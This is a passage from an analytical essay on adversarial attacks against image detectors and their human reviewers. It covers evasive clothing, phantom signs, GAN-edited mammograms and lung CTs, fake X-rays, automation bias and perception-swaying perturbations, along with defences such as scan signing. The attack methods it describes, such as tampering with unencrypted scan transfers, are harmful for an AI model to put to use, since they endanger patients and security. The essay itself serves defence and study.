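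A second type of sensor helps most when the attacker hasn't planned for it. The TNO pattern, made for visible light, reduced accuracy by only 7% in daytime infrared and 2% at night. But *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes designed for both kinds of camera. In 116 videos of volunteers, the clothes evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal images. Adding a camera at another angle has similar limits. It would hinder the car with the screens, which adapts its patches to one camera position at a time, but would help much less against clothes that work from nearly every side.

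A simple way to filter out split-second phantoms is to check how long an object stays in view. Real stop signs usually stay in view for several seconds, so a car could ignore any that appear for less than a second. It can't safely wait that long to react to a pedestrian, because a child may run out from between parked cars, and at 30 miles per hour the car travels 13 metres in a second. Patterns that last are harder to filter out. In the shadow study, tracking the lane lines over time prevented between 58.5% and 68.0% of the false lanes.

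Success rates per frame can also overstate how well an attack hides someone over time. Suppose clothing hides its wearer in 90% of frames and the frames are independent. The chance of staying hidden for 50 frames in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a system that reacts to a single detection will almost certainly raise the alarm. If the system waits for ten detections in a row to avoid false alarms, it will almost certainly miss the wearer. In practice, neighbouring frames look alike, so the clothing tends to fail for several frames in a row, for instance when the wearer turns. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, designed shirts, trousers and hats to stay effective throughout a walking video.

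Nassi and colleagues' own defence uses the context of a detected road sign. Four small models each check one aspect: whether the sign's location is sensible, whether its surface looks like a sign or like the bricks behind it, whether its brightness is normal, and whether its depth is right as the car moves. A fifth model combines their outputs. On the test images, the system caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. The real signs came from night drives through a city and the phantoms from nine surfaces, so results may be worse in daylight or on a new surface. The system only checks objects that the detector has reported, so it can't find anything that an attack has hidden.

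Patch detectors search the image for the pattern itself, and some defences also alert a person when they suspect one. Many of these defences target small patches. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) shows that patch size affects how well they work, and that one outfit covered in a pattern can defeat several of them. The 2026 paper on spectral decomposition proposes a defence meant to handle both patches and whole garments. Checking the size of the compressed video file may be a simpler way to detect overlays like TNO's. The pattern adds fine detail that the camera's optics would not normally produce, and van Lier and colleagues note that this can make the file larger even when nobody can see a difference on the screen.

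## Altered medical scans shown to radiologists

A patch or a faint pattern can fool a detector while leaving the real object in view for a careful person to find. A radiologist cannot check an edited scan against the real object, because the scan is the only view of the inside of the patient's body. If an attacker removes a tumour from the scan or adds a fake one, the software and the radiologist receive the same false picture.

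### Invisible noise and edited anatomy

Much research on attacking medical AI uses invisible noise instead. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise cancer in chest CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans, then changed each pixel by at most 0.004. That is about one brightness level in 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT scans, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.7% on MRI scans.

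Faint changes that fool the software leave the tumour visible to a radiologist. Some may also sway human perception, but they don't add or remove anything. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that an expert may easily catch such an attack because the software's answer doesn't match the picture. Bernstein and colleagues' experiment with sham AI results showed that this is too optimistic if the expert trusts the software.

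An attack that changes a scan's content doesn't depend on the radiologist's trust in AI, and it works even in a hospital that has none. If the hospital does use AI, the software's agreement may falsely reassure the radiologist, who will take it for a second opinion even though both opinions rest on the same forged scan. In the earlier formula for full review, h(1 − c), c is the reviewer's chance of finding what the software missed. Editing the content lowers c directly, as erasing an intruder from a camera feed does, while invisible noise lowers it only through automation bias.

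### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

Zhou and colleagues tested both software and people on altered mammograms. They collected 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer, and trained a model to distinguish images with cancer from images without it. They altered the images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network learns to produce fake images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. One generator inserted cancerous-looking tissue into normal mammograms, and another removed it from mammograms of women with cancer.

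Before the attack, the classifier correctly identified only 44 of 74 test images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. When the researchers replaced those 363 correctly classified images with altered versions, the classifier misclassified 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancer succeeded for 42 of 44 images (95.5%), and adding it succeeded for 209 of 319 (65.5%). The overall rate mostly reflects added cancers, so it understates how well the more dangerous attack, removing cancer, worked.

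Five radiologists who specialised in breast imaging then looked at mammograms in five sessions:

1. They viewed 100 mammograms that they knew were real.
2. They judged 100 more, all of them real, though the researchers didn't say so.
3. They judged 436 images, half of them altered.
4. They studied 100 training examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, with no further explanation.
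5. They judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

For each image they judged, they answered "real", "not real" or "unsure". The table compares the third session with the fifth.

| Reader (years of experience) | Altered images identified, before training | After | Real images identified, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
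| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The range of 29% to 71% that the paper highlights comes from the third session alone. After training, it was 27% to 70%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the four more experienced readers recognise altered images with little or no loss of accuracy on real ones. That seems generous, because only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 found more altered images but lost even more accuracy on real ones, which suggests this reader had become more inclined to answer "not real" to everything. Reader 1 found no more altered images and doubted more real ones, Reader 4 hardly changed, and Reader 5 got worse. The five readers' average share of correct answers was 64% both before and after training. Better training might do more, since nobody explained to the readers what to look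 for.

Even Reader 4 would struggle in a real clinic. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, a radiologist who identified 70% of altered images and wrongly doubted 5% of real ones would raise about 700 false suspicions for every altered image found. Reader 4 also seems to have needed altered images for comparison. In the second session, where every image was real, this reader accepted only 60% as real, compared with 94% of the real images in the third session.

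The experiment did not test an object detector, because its model classified whole images and drew no boxes. A detector would presumably draw a box around an inserted tumour and direct the radiologist's attention to it, but the study can't show how much difference that would make. The readers judged only whether images were real, without seeing the model's answer, and made no diagnoses. A radiologist who accepts an altered image as real might still decide that the inserted tissue is harmless. Multiplying the 69.1% by the share of altered images that readers missed would therefore not give the attack's chance of success.

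### Lung scans that radiologists diagnosed

An earlier experiment, *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), did ask radiologists for diagnoses. The researchers altered three-dimensional CT scans of the lungs with software that blanks out a small region, then uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One version, trained on large nodules that suggest cancer, inserts such a nodule. Another, trained on tiny benign nodules, replaces a large nodule with healthy-looking tissue. With a hospital's permission, the researchers also showed that an intruder could intercept its scans, which travelled unencrypted from the CT scanner to the image archive.

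Mirsky and colleagues added cancer to 30 scans, removed it from 30 and left 20 alone. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed the 80 scans without knowing about the attack. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases where it had been added, and judged the patient healthy in 94% of the cases where it had been removed, although the paper's table of individual readings gives 90% (81 of 90) for the removals. They agreed that a third of the patients with added cancers needed surgery or a biopsy immediately. One radiologist noted some noise where a nodule had been, but none reported anything else odd about the scans.

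On the untouched scans, the radiologists found cancer in 29 of 30 readings of sick patients and made no mistakes on healthy ones. Their chance of finding a cancer was about 0.97 on real scans and between 0.06 and 0.10 on scans from which the attack had removed it. The sham AI in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues reduced the chance of finding a cancer less, to between 0.67 and 0.79.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to identify real, fake and removed nodules in 20 more scans, five of each kind. Added cancers still fooled them 60% of the time and removals 87%. Each figure rests on only 15 readings, and the task had changed from diagnosing disease to spotting tampering, so the before-and-after comparison is rough. It makes sense that the warning helped more with added cancers, because a suspicious radiologist can examine a nodule closely,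 while a removal leaves only ordinary-looking tissue. The three radiologists reported a removed nodule seven times and were right twice.

Cruder editing was easier to spot. When the researchers automatically pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fakes but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted tumours had mismatched noise and cut across airways.

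A lung-cancer screening model also misdiagnosed every altered patient, according to the paper's text. The radiologists didn't see its results, so the experiment did not test whether seeing the software make the same mistake would have made them more confident. Their error rate on scans with cancer removed was already so high that it could hardly have risen.

### Editing with general-purpose tools

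In 2019 an attacker had to train a GAN on medical images, but commercial image generators have since removed much of that work. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four radiologists on chest X-rays made with gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, which showed four conditions, including pneumonia and a collapsed lung. The radiologists identified as fake 56.1% of the images generated from a text description alone, but only 34.0% of those made by adding disease to a healthy person's real X-ray. They mistook 7.6% of the real X-rays for fakes.

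Using a real X-ray probably helps because the model can keep the patient's ribs, the exposure and the grain of the image, and only has to generate the disease. The radiologists would probably do worse in practice, where they have no reason to expect fakes, than in this study, where 80% of the images were fake. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the added disease was medically convincing, and a radiologist making a diagnosis might have questioned it.

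Another 2026 experiment shows how much the expectation of fakes matters. In the study described in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), 17 radiologists rated the technical quality of X-rays, some of them made by ChatGPT, without knowing the study's real purpose. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% of the radiologists mentioned AI-generated images. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) gives this as seven of the 17, though the figure is sometimes misreported as the share of fake images they detected. Once they knew that there were fakes, they classified 75% of the images correctly, and years of experience made no difference. These fakes were generated from scratch, so the results may overstate how well radiologists would spot a small edit to a real scan.

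### When the picture is right and the software is wrong

The readers in these studies never saw an AI result, so the studies can't show what happens when the scan is intact but the software's answer is wrong, as after an attack with invisible noise. In the experiment described earlier, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*) measured how radiologists responded to suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of which were wrong. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings.

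| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Bias towards suggestions that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

The last column is the study's average bias score, which is higher when readers followed the wrong suggestions more. The inexperienced group was 11 radiologists who had read mammograms for five months on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that measured performance only with a working system would see almost no difference between beginners and experts. When the suggestion was wrong, moderate experience helped little, and even the experts, who did best, got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

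These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have done alone. In an experiment published in July 2026 and reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen and colleagues had ten people read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently, with fewer and shorter fixations.

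When the tool put false marks on healthy mammograms, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, the opposite of what an attacker would want. The tool shows a score beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. In one healthy case with marks scored at 35%, 35% and 10%, the number of readers who saw something suspicious fell from six to two. If low scores do reassure readers, an attacker who can only produce low-scoring false marks might make a radiologist less worried.

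In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers viewed brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% for the same scans without the marks. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without the marks. The 30 readings per group and condition are too few to rule out a small effect on very experienced readers, but the results suggest that fabrication attacks would work best on inexperienced ones.

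The measured size of automation bias depends much on how researchers count it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI. Wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct estimate about 7% of the time. This is far below the drops in the mammography studies, partly because the figure includes only cases where the expert was right at first. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

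### Reading before the AI result appears

One possible remedy is to have radiologists record their own opinion before they see the software's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test of this by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues. They gave six breast radiologists AI ratings, 30% of which they had secretly shifted by one BI-RADS category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw the rating first, and changed their answer towards the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after their own reading.

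The difference is only four cases. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, because a radiologist who sees the AI rating first might have chosen the wrong category anyway. The study is also small, and far more of its AI ratings were wrong than a hospital would tolerate. Still, it gives little reason to think that the order alone protects anyone. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) studied trainees who read first and then reassessed with AI. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

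A radiologist's first reading may be more useful as a record. If radiologists must save their opinion before the AI result appears, the hospital can find every case in which they changed their diagnosis after seeing the result and send those cases to a second radiologist. If an attack on the software changed many diagnoses, the changes would appear in these records.

The software also has to hide its result until then. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) found that in Germany's breast-screening programme, the list of examinations waiting to be read already showed whether the AI had labelled each one "normal". Some radiologists went through all the "normal" ones together, so they knew the AI's result before opening the first image.

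None of this helps against edited anatomy. The radiologist's independent first opinion will be an honest reading of a false picture.

### Signing the scan

Digital signatures defend against edited scans. The scanner uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the image data. The radiologist's viewing software checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. If anyone changes the image after signing, the check fails, however realistic the edit looks.

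The message authentication code described earlier for cameras uses one shared key, so any device that can check an image can also create a valid code for an altered one. This is a bigger problem in a hospital, where a scan may stay in an archive for years and many computers need to open it.

DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, supports digital signatures. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues reported that they had never seen a hospital use the feature, although some archive vendors offered it. One vendor with more than 2,000 installations told the researchers that its hospitals didn't even encrypt images in transit, because this was "not common practice". The 2026 studies still recommend that hospitals introduce signatures. RSNA recommends attaching a signature linked to the technologist when the image is captured, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding transfer logs and other records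 of where each image has been.

Signing has gaps that a hospital would need to plan for. As with cameras, a signature doesn't help if the scanner itself alters the image. Malware in the viewing software could also alter the image after the signature is checked. Older scans and scans from other clinics may have no signature. If the viewer displays unsigned images without a warning, an attacker can delete the signature. Ordinary processing, such as resizing an image or saving it in another format, also breaks a signature, so the hospital has to keep the signed original or sign each new version. If radiologists see broken signatures every day for innocent reasons, they may learn to ignore them.

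An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the image. Tampering disturbs this signal, which can show which part of a scan has changed. However, the watermark adds noise to a picture in which small details matter. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used one.

### Earlier scans, notes and second tests

Radiologists usually read a scan alongside the patient's history, notes and earlier images. Zhou and colleagues point out that these can expose a scan that an attacker has replaced completely, because the anatomy won't match. A small edit is harder to catch this way because the patient's ribs and blood vessels still match earlier scans, and a real new cancer could also appear as a nodule that wasn't there before.

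Earlier scans help more against a removal, but only if the tumour was already visible in one of them. A nodule that was visible in March and gone by September without treatment should prompt questions. But a person at a first screening has no earlier scans to compare, and an attacker with access to the archive could edit the old scans too.

Wang and colleagues took the edited X-rays that each radiologist had failed to recognise and showed them each one beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked the fake 79.1% of the time for one model and 84.4% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. If they guessed whenever they saw no difference, they truly recognised about 58% and 69% of the fakes. That is a large improvement, since they had missed all of these fakes before, but they knew that exactly one X-ray in each pair was fake. The real X-ray also came from a different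 patient. An earlier X-ray of the same patient could make an edit easier to see, because it would remove the differences between two bodies, but the study didn't test this.

A second test is the best check on a cancer added to a scan. A biopsy will find no tumour, and a new scan will show none unless the attacker alters that too. Mirsky and colleagues warn that the attacker may already have succeeded by the time of the second test, for instance if a politician has withdrawn from an election after the diagnosis. A removed cancer doesn't normally lead to a second test, because the altered scan shows nothing to follow up. Alarm review has the same weakness, since reviewers can check a fabricated object that raises an alarm but aren't alerted to a hidden one.

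### Automatic tamper detection

Software is good at detecting noise that people can't see. The best detection model that Joel and colleagues tested identified their noise attacks with 100% accuracy on CT scans and mammograms and 90% accuracy on MRI scans. The model had been trained on similar attacks. It was less accurate when the noise was very weak, although weak noise also does less damage to the diagnosis.

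Detecting edited anatomy requires different methods, and there is less evidence for them. Mirsky and colleagues tried a technique that finds edits in ordinary photographs from the camera's characteristic noise. It didn't work on CT scans without adaptation, because reconstructing a CT image from many measurements changes the noise. General-purpose AI models don't easily solve the problem either. In the study that RSNA describes, four of them, including GPT-5, scored between 57% and 85% on the ChatGPT images, about the same range as individual radiologists. Newer models may detect fakes better, but newer generators may also make them harder to detect.

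The detection company AI or Not announced in May 2026 that its product had found every fake X-ray in a test based on that study's images, with an overall accuracy of 95%. AI had generated these fakes from scratch, and a scan with one small edited region could be much harder to detect. If the product missed no fakes, all its errors were false alarms, and if half the test images were real, it wrongly flagged about 10% of those. At that rate, a hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a day would have to investigate about 100 genuine ones daily, and might go for years without receiving a fake.

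## Image changes that sway human perception itself

Faint patterns calculated to fool a model can also shift people's judgements in the direction the attacker wants, although they are usually assumed to affect only the software. Researchers have tested this on people since 2018. Patterns calculated against ordinary models have an effect so weak that it takes a special experiment to measure, but those calculated against models trained to resist attacks can change what most people report seeing.

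### A sixteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave people too little time to look at an image properly. Each of 38 volunteers saw a photograph for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut short further processing of the image. The volunteer then pressed one of two buttons to classify the photograph as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session. People make mistakes after such a short glimpse even when the photograph is unaltered, so a small rise in the error rate is easier to measure.

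Nobody can calculate a pattern against a brain directly, because that would require the brain's equivalent of a network's parameters. Elsayed and colleagues instead relied on transfer, which means that a pattern that fools several models often fools another that the attacker has never seen. They attacked ten networks together, each behind a filter that imitated the eye's blurry peripheral vision. The pattern changed pixels by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, four times the limit in the Exeter attack. People could see the pattern, but with unlimited time they would generally still have recognised the animal.

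Volunteers made more mistakes on the altered photographs, but any visible noise makes a picture harder to read, so the important comparison was with photographs that carried the same pattern upside down. Flipping keeps the strength and texture of the noise but moves each part of it away from the part of the image it was meant to alter. On two networks not used to calculate the patterns, the upright patterns worked between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of answers. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) presents the same data again and reports that people's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with upright patterns than with flipped ones.

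In some trials, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, a volunteer might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an image of an aeroplane with a pattern that pushed the networks towards "dog". People chose the class the pattern favoured more than half of the time in all three groups of images, which a loss of image quality alone would not explain. The bias was statistically significant in quick decisions but not in slow ones. People may be more vulnerable when they decide quickly, or they may have decided quickly on the images where the pattern worked best.

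Part of the rise in errors may come from strong upright patterns covering the details that distinguish cats from dogs, a possibility that Veerabadran and colleagues accept. When they repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with upright patterns, compared with 8.9% for the control. The cause matters less for security than for a theory of vision, because an attacker benefits when the reviewer misses an object, whatever the reason.

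### Guessing the machine's answer

People may also be able to tell how a fooled machine has labelled an image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments, most of which asked people to guess the label a machine had given to a strange image. Some images were abstract patterns, such as a golden blob that a network classified as a bagel. Offered the machine's label and a random one, people picked the machine's for 74% of these images, and 98% of participants did better than chance. In another experiment, which used photographs with a patch of noise covering about 2% of the image in one corner, 87% did better than chance. The patch's designers had already noticed that it sometimes looked like a tiny version of the object the machine reported.

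Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the share of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how often they agree with the machine. In two experiments where Zhou and Firestone offered 48 labels at once, nearly 90% of people beat chance, yet on average they matched the machine on only about 10% of images, compared with 2% for random guessing. None of the 335 participants matched it on half of the images. By the same scoring method, about 45% of blindfolded people would have counted as agreeing with the machine.

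Dujmović and colleagues then varied the wrong answers offered alongside the network's label. With three random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The figure fell to 28.5% when the alternatives also fitted the image's obvious colours and shapes. For example, for a fluorescent orange curve that the network called a volcano, people could also choose a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. On static-like images the team made, people did no better than chance.

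This reply is convincing about the size of the effect, and people seem to have made educated guesses from superficial features. But a reviewer usually sees one label without alternatives, which is closer to the easy version of the test than to the hard one. For example, a reviewer may see an orange curve in a box labeled "volcano" without being shown "table lamp" as another option.

Guessing the machine's mistake is also different from making the same mistake. Zhou and Firestone compare such guessing to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A guard who can see why the detector reported a gun may dismiss the alarm more confidently, though neither team tested this.

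### Two nearly identical pictures

When someone looks at a clear photograph of a dog, the evidence for "dog" is so strong that a slight push towards "cat" doesn't change the answer. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one photograph, altered in different ways, and asked which looked more like a cat. The photograph didn't have to contain a cat, and sometimes it showed an omelette. Because the two versions were otherwise identical, the evidence for the real object didn't favour either one, and even a very slight influence could decide the choice.

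The images stayed on the screen until the person answered. Veerabadran and colleagues limited the change to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels and calculated each pattern against six networks. They also designed the patterns to work even if the image was rotated, resized or shifted, since people at home sit at different distances from different screens. The table shows the three main comparisons, and its last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices moved from an even split, across all four brightness limits.

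| People | One version altered to look | Other version | Shift towards the predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | more like what it shows | altered to look less like what it shows | 3 to 5 points |
| 396 | more like another category | same pattern, flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 389 | more like another category | altered to look more like a third category | 5 to 7 points |

Each comparison covers a weakness in the others. In the first, the pattern might make a cat more cat-like simply by sharpening the picture. In the second, the flipped and upright patterns have the same strength and texture, but the upright one distorts the image more visibly, so people might have picked whichever version looked more damaged, though a separate test suggested that they didn't. In the third, people saw the same pair under two different questions, such as "which is more like a dog?" and "which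 is more like a bottle?", and their choices changed with the question, which a general preference for sharp or damaged images can't explain. However, the questions are rather silly, and people may have interpreted them in different ways.

Even a change of two brightness levels had a measurable effect. In the third comparison, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time at that level of change, while a network that wasn't used to calculate the changes made it 85.3% of the time. Although the changes influenced people's choices, people still made few mistakes when asked to name what was in a single altered image, even at 16 levels.

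### Attacks on robust models

Image changes have much larger effects on people when they are calculated against models that are harder to fool. In adversarial training, a standard defence, developers attack a model repeatedly while training it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, calculated changes against such "robust" models and tested them on 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine kinds of animal.

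At the strength they emphasise, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the change was designed to make people see a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Equally large changes calculated against an ordinary model had no such targeted effect. Showing the images for between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the errors aren't due only to a brief glimpse, although even 800 milliseconds is a short look.

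Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change across the image to 30 units, instead of limiting the change to any one pixel. Spread evenly, a change of that size would alter each colour value by about 20 of 255 levels, which is more than the largest limit in the side-by-side tests. The attack can also concentrate the change where it has the most effect. Random noise of the same total strength does not alter people's answers, so the effect depends on where the change is made.

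An ordinary network can change its answer because of patterns that mean nothing to people. Adversarial training removes many of these weaknesses, so a change that still fools the network probably has to add something people also use to recognise an animal. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this in *L-WISE*, where they used the method to help beginners learn to classify images. They used robust models to exaggerate the features of the correct category, such as a moth's wing spots, and showed the easier images first. When the beginners later classified unaltered images of moths, skin lesions or colon tissue, they beat chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than a control group's. The method therefore seems to work beyond everyday photographs, but this experiment pushed novices towards the right answer rather than a wrong one, and part of the gain may come from the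 order of the images.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found a similar effect on very small photographs when the attack could change pixel values by at most 8 brightness levels. The attack fooled their best robust model on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified these altered images about 25% less accurately than the originals. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team labelled 727 of them "invalid" because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Three raters, all from the research team, are too few to give a reliable rate, and such small photographs are hard to read even without an attack.

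An altered image that changes what people see is invalid for comparing models, because it isn't fair to mark a model wrong for calling a picture a deer when it now looks like one. The same change is the best possible result for an attacker, because it can also mislead the person reviewing the detector's output. If an altered frame makes an intruder look like a bush, the guard's mistake is reasonable, but the intruder is still at the fence. Such an attack has much in common with editing a tumour out of a scan.

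### When people and robust models disagree

However, an image that fools a robust model won't necessarily fool a person. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust models disagreed, with one reporting a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit. They largely agreed with one another, and the majority answer among the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. Yet each of the four models matched people's answers only 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures aimed at it.

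The average over the four models had to be 50%, because the two models always disagreed and the person had to side with one of them. That last figure is therefore not as bad as it sounds. The experiment could have shown that one model consistently agreed with people, but it didn't. The results for 17 other robust models, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. Those models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

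An attacker could therefore use a robust model to find changes that might sway a guard, but would have to test them on people to learn which ones work. Gaziv and colleagues' results also support this, since people typically needed a change about twice as strong as a robust model did to be equally affected.

### Cues that people and networks share

Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. The regularities they mean involve many pixels at once, such as the way short edges line up into the outline of an ear, unlike simple statistics such as average brightness and contrast. A pattern can strengthen the regularities associated with cats without depicting a cat, and a viewer may take it for noise.

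The main evidence is that two very different kinds of network both predicted people's choices. Convolutional networks build up an image from small neighbouring areas, somewhat as the visual system does, while self-attention networks can relate distant parts of the image directly. In a direct comparison, people more often chose the images altered with self-attention networks, which would be unexpected if the effect depended on a network being built like the brain. The self-attention patterns followed edges more closely, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges in its pattern, though the correlation was weak (0.16).

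The explanation is plausible but vague about which regularities matter. It fits the results with robust models if adversarial training makes a network depend more on cues that people also use. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports a related difference between robust and standard models of human brain-scan data, but that evidence concerns brain activity, not what people choose.

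### From naming animals to reviewing alarms

None of these studies tested professional reviewers or showed people a detector's box, label or score. Most participants named an object that filled much of the picture, whereas a baggage screener searches a cluttered bag for something that probably isn't there. The pattern also can't influence reviewers who never see it. This happens when an attack changes only the detector's copy of the image, or when reviewers see only images that raise an alarm and the attack hides the object from the detector.

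A rough calculation gives an idea of what the small effects could do elsewhere. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, treats a person's impression of an image as a value that varies randomly along a bell curve. If people pick the predicted one of two images with probability p, the pattern has shifted their impression by

d = √2 · z(p)

where z turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.56, the middle of the range in the flipped-pattern test, d is about 0.21. Suppose a guard under full review has a 70% chance of noticing an intruder the detector missed, and a pattern makes the intruder look less like a person by the same amount. Then z(0.7) = 0.52, and 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31, which corresponds to a 62% chance. With h = 0.8, as in the earlier examples, the attack's chance of success rises from 24% to 30%. By the same reasoning, a guard who would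 accept 30% of false boxes would accept 38%.

The effect is smaller in clear cases. A 97% chance of spotting something would fall only to about 95%, whereas the wrong "normal" labels in the sham AI experiment lowered radiologists' rate from 97% to below 80%. Based on these figures, an attacker who fools an ordinary detector probably gains far more from the reviewer's trust in it than from the pattern's direct effect on the reviewer's perception. This calculation assumes that people can be pushed towards "nothing there" as easily as towards "cat", which none of these experiments tested.

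Time pressure probably makes reviewers more susceptible to these changes, though it's hard to say how much. No reviewer sees each image for only 63 milliseconds followed by a burst of noise, and participants in the X-ray experiment with misplaced frames had 15 seconds per bag. But a person searching an image looks at each spot for only a few tenths of a second, about as long as Gaziv and colleagues showed their images, and a screener with a queue may not look at the same spot twice. A second look should help against a weak pattern, but it may not help against a change calculated with a robust model, since longer viewing made little difference to the effect of such changes.

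Choosing a robust detector can also make some attacks more likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker can make an ordinary detector report a false person 80% of the time, but the guard sees an empty field and accepts only 5% of the false boxes. The attack succeeds 4% of the time. The attack might fool a robust detector only 30% of the time, but if the pattern now has to look something like a person, the guard might accept 60% of the false boxes, and the attack would succeed 18% of the time. Robustness still clearly helps against a hiding attack under alarm review, where only the detector's failure counts. Testing the detector alone would show an improvement in both cases but would not measure the guard's extra mistakes in the first.

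An experiment could separate the pattern's effect on reviewers' perception from the influence of the detector's answer. Researchers would show trained reviewers the same scenes with an upright or flipped pattern, and independently vary whether a detection box appears. They could then measure the effect of changing either the pattern or the box while the other stays the same. Attackers would care most about the case where the detector draws a false box around a patch of bushes that the pattern has already made look slightly more like a person.

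## How trust in a detector rises and falls under attack: a 2025 simulation

The experiments on altered images treated each picture separately. At work, a reviewer sees the same detector's answers for months, and its track record affects how closely they check the next one. An attack can therefore change later decisions as well as the current one. Fan and colleagues modelled this effect in the 2025 paper that also counted how few adversarial-example papers consider people. They represented the reviewer's reliance on the AI with a single equation and simulated sequences of ten tasks, without human subjects.

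### The reliance equation

Reliance in the model is a number. If it is at or above a threshold, the person accepts the AI's answer without forming an opinion. If it is below the threshold, the person decides alone. After each task, the person scores the AI's performance, and reliance moves towards that score:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest score

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly past results affect the person's current trust. With α = 0.8, the latest score counts for a fifth of the new value. With α = 0.2, it counts for four-fifths, so one bad result can cancel the effect of many good ones.

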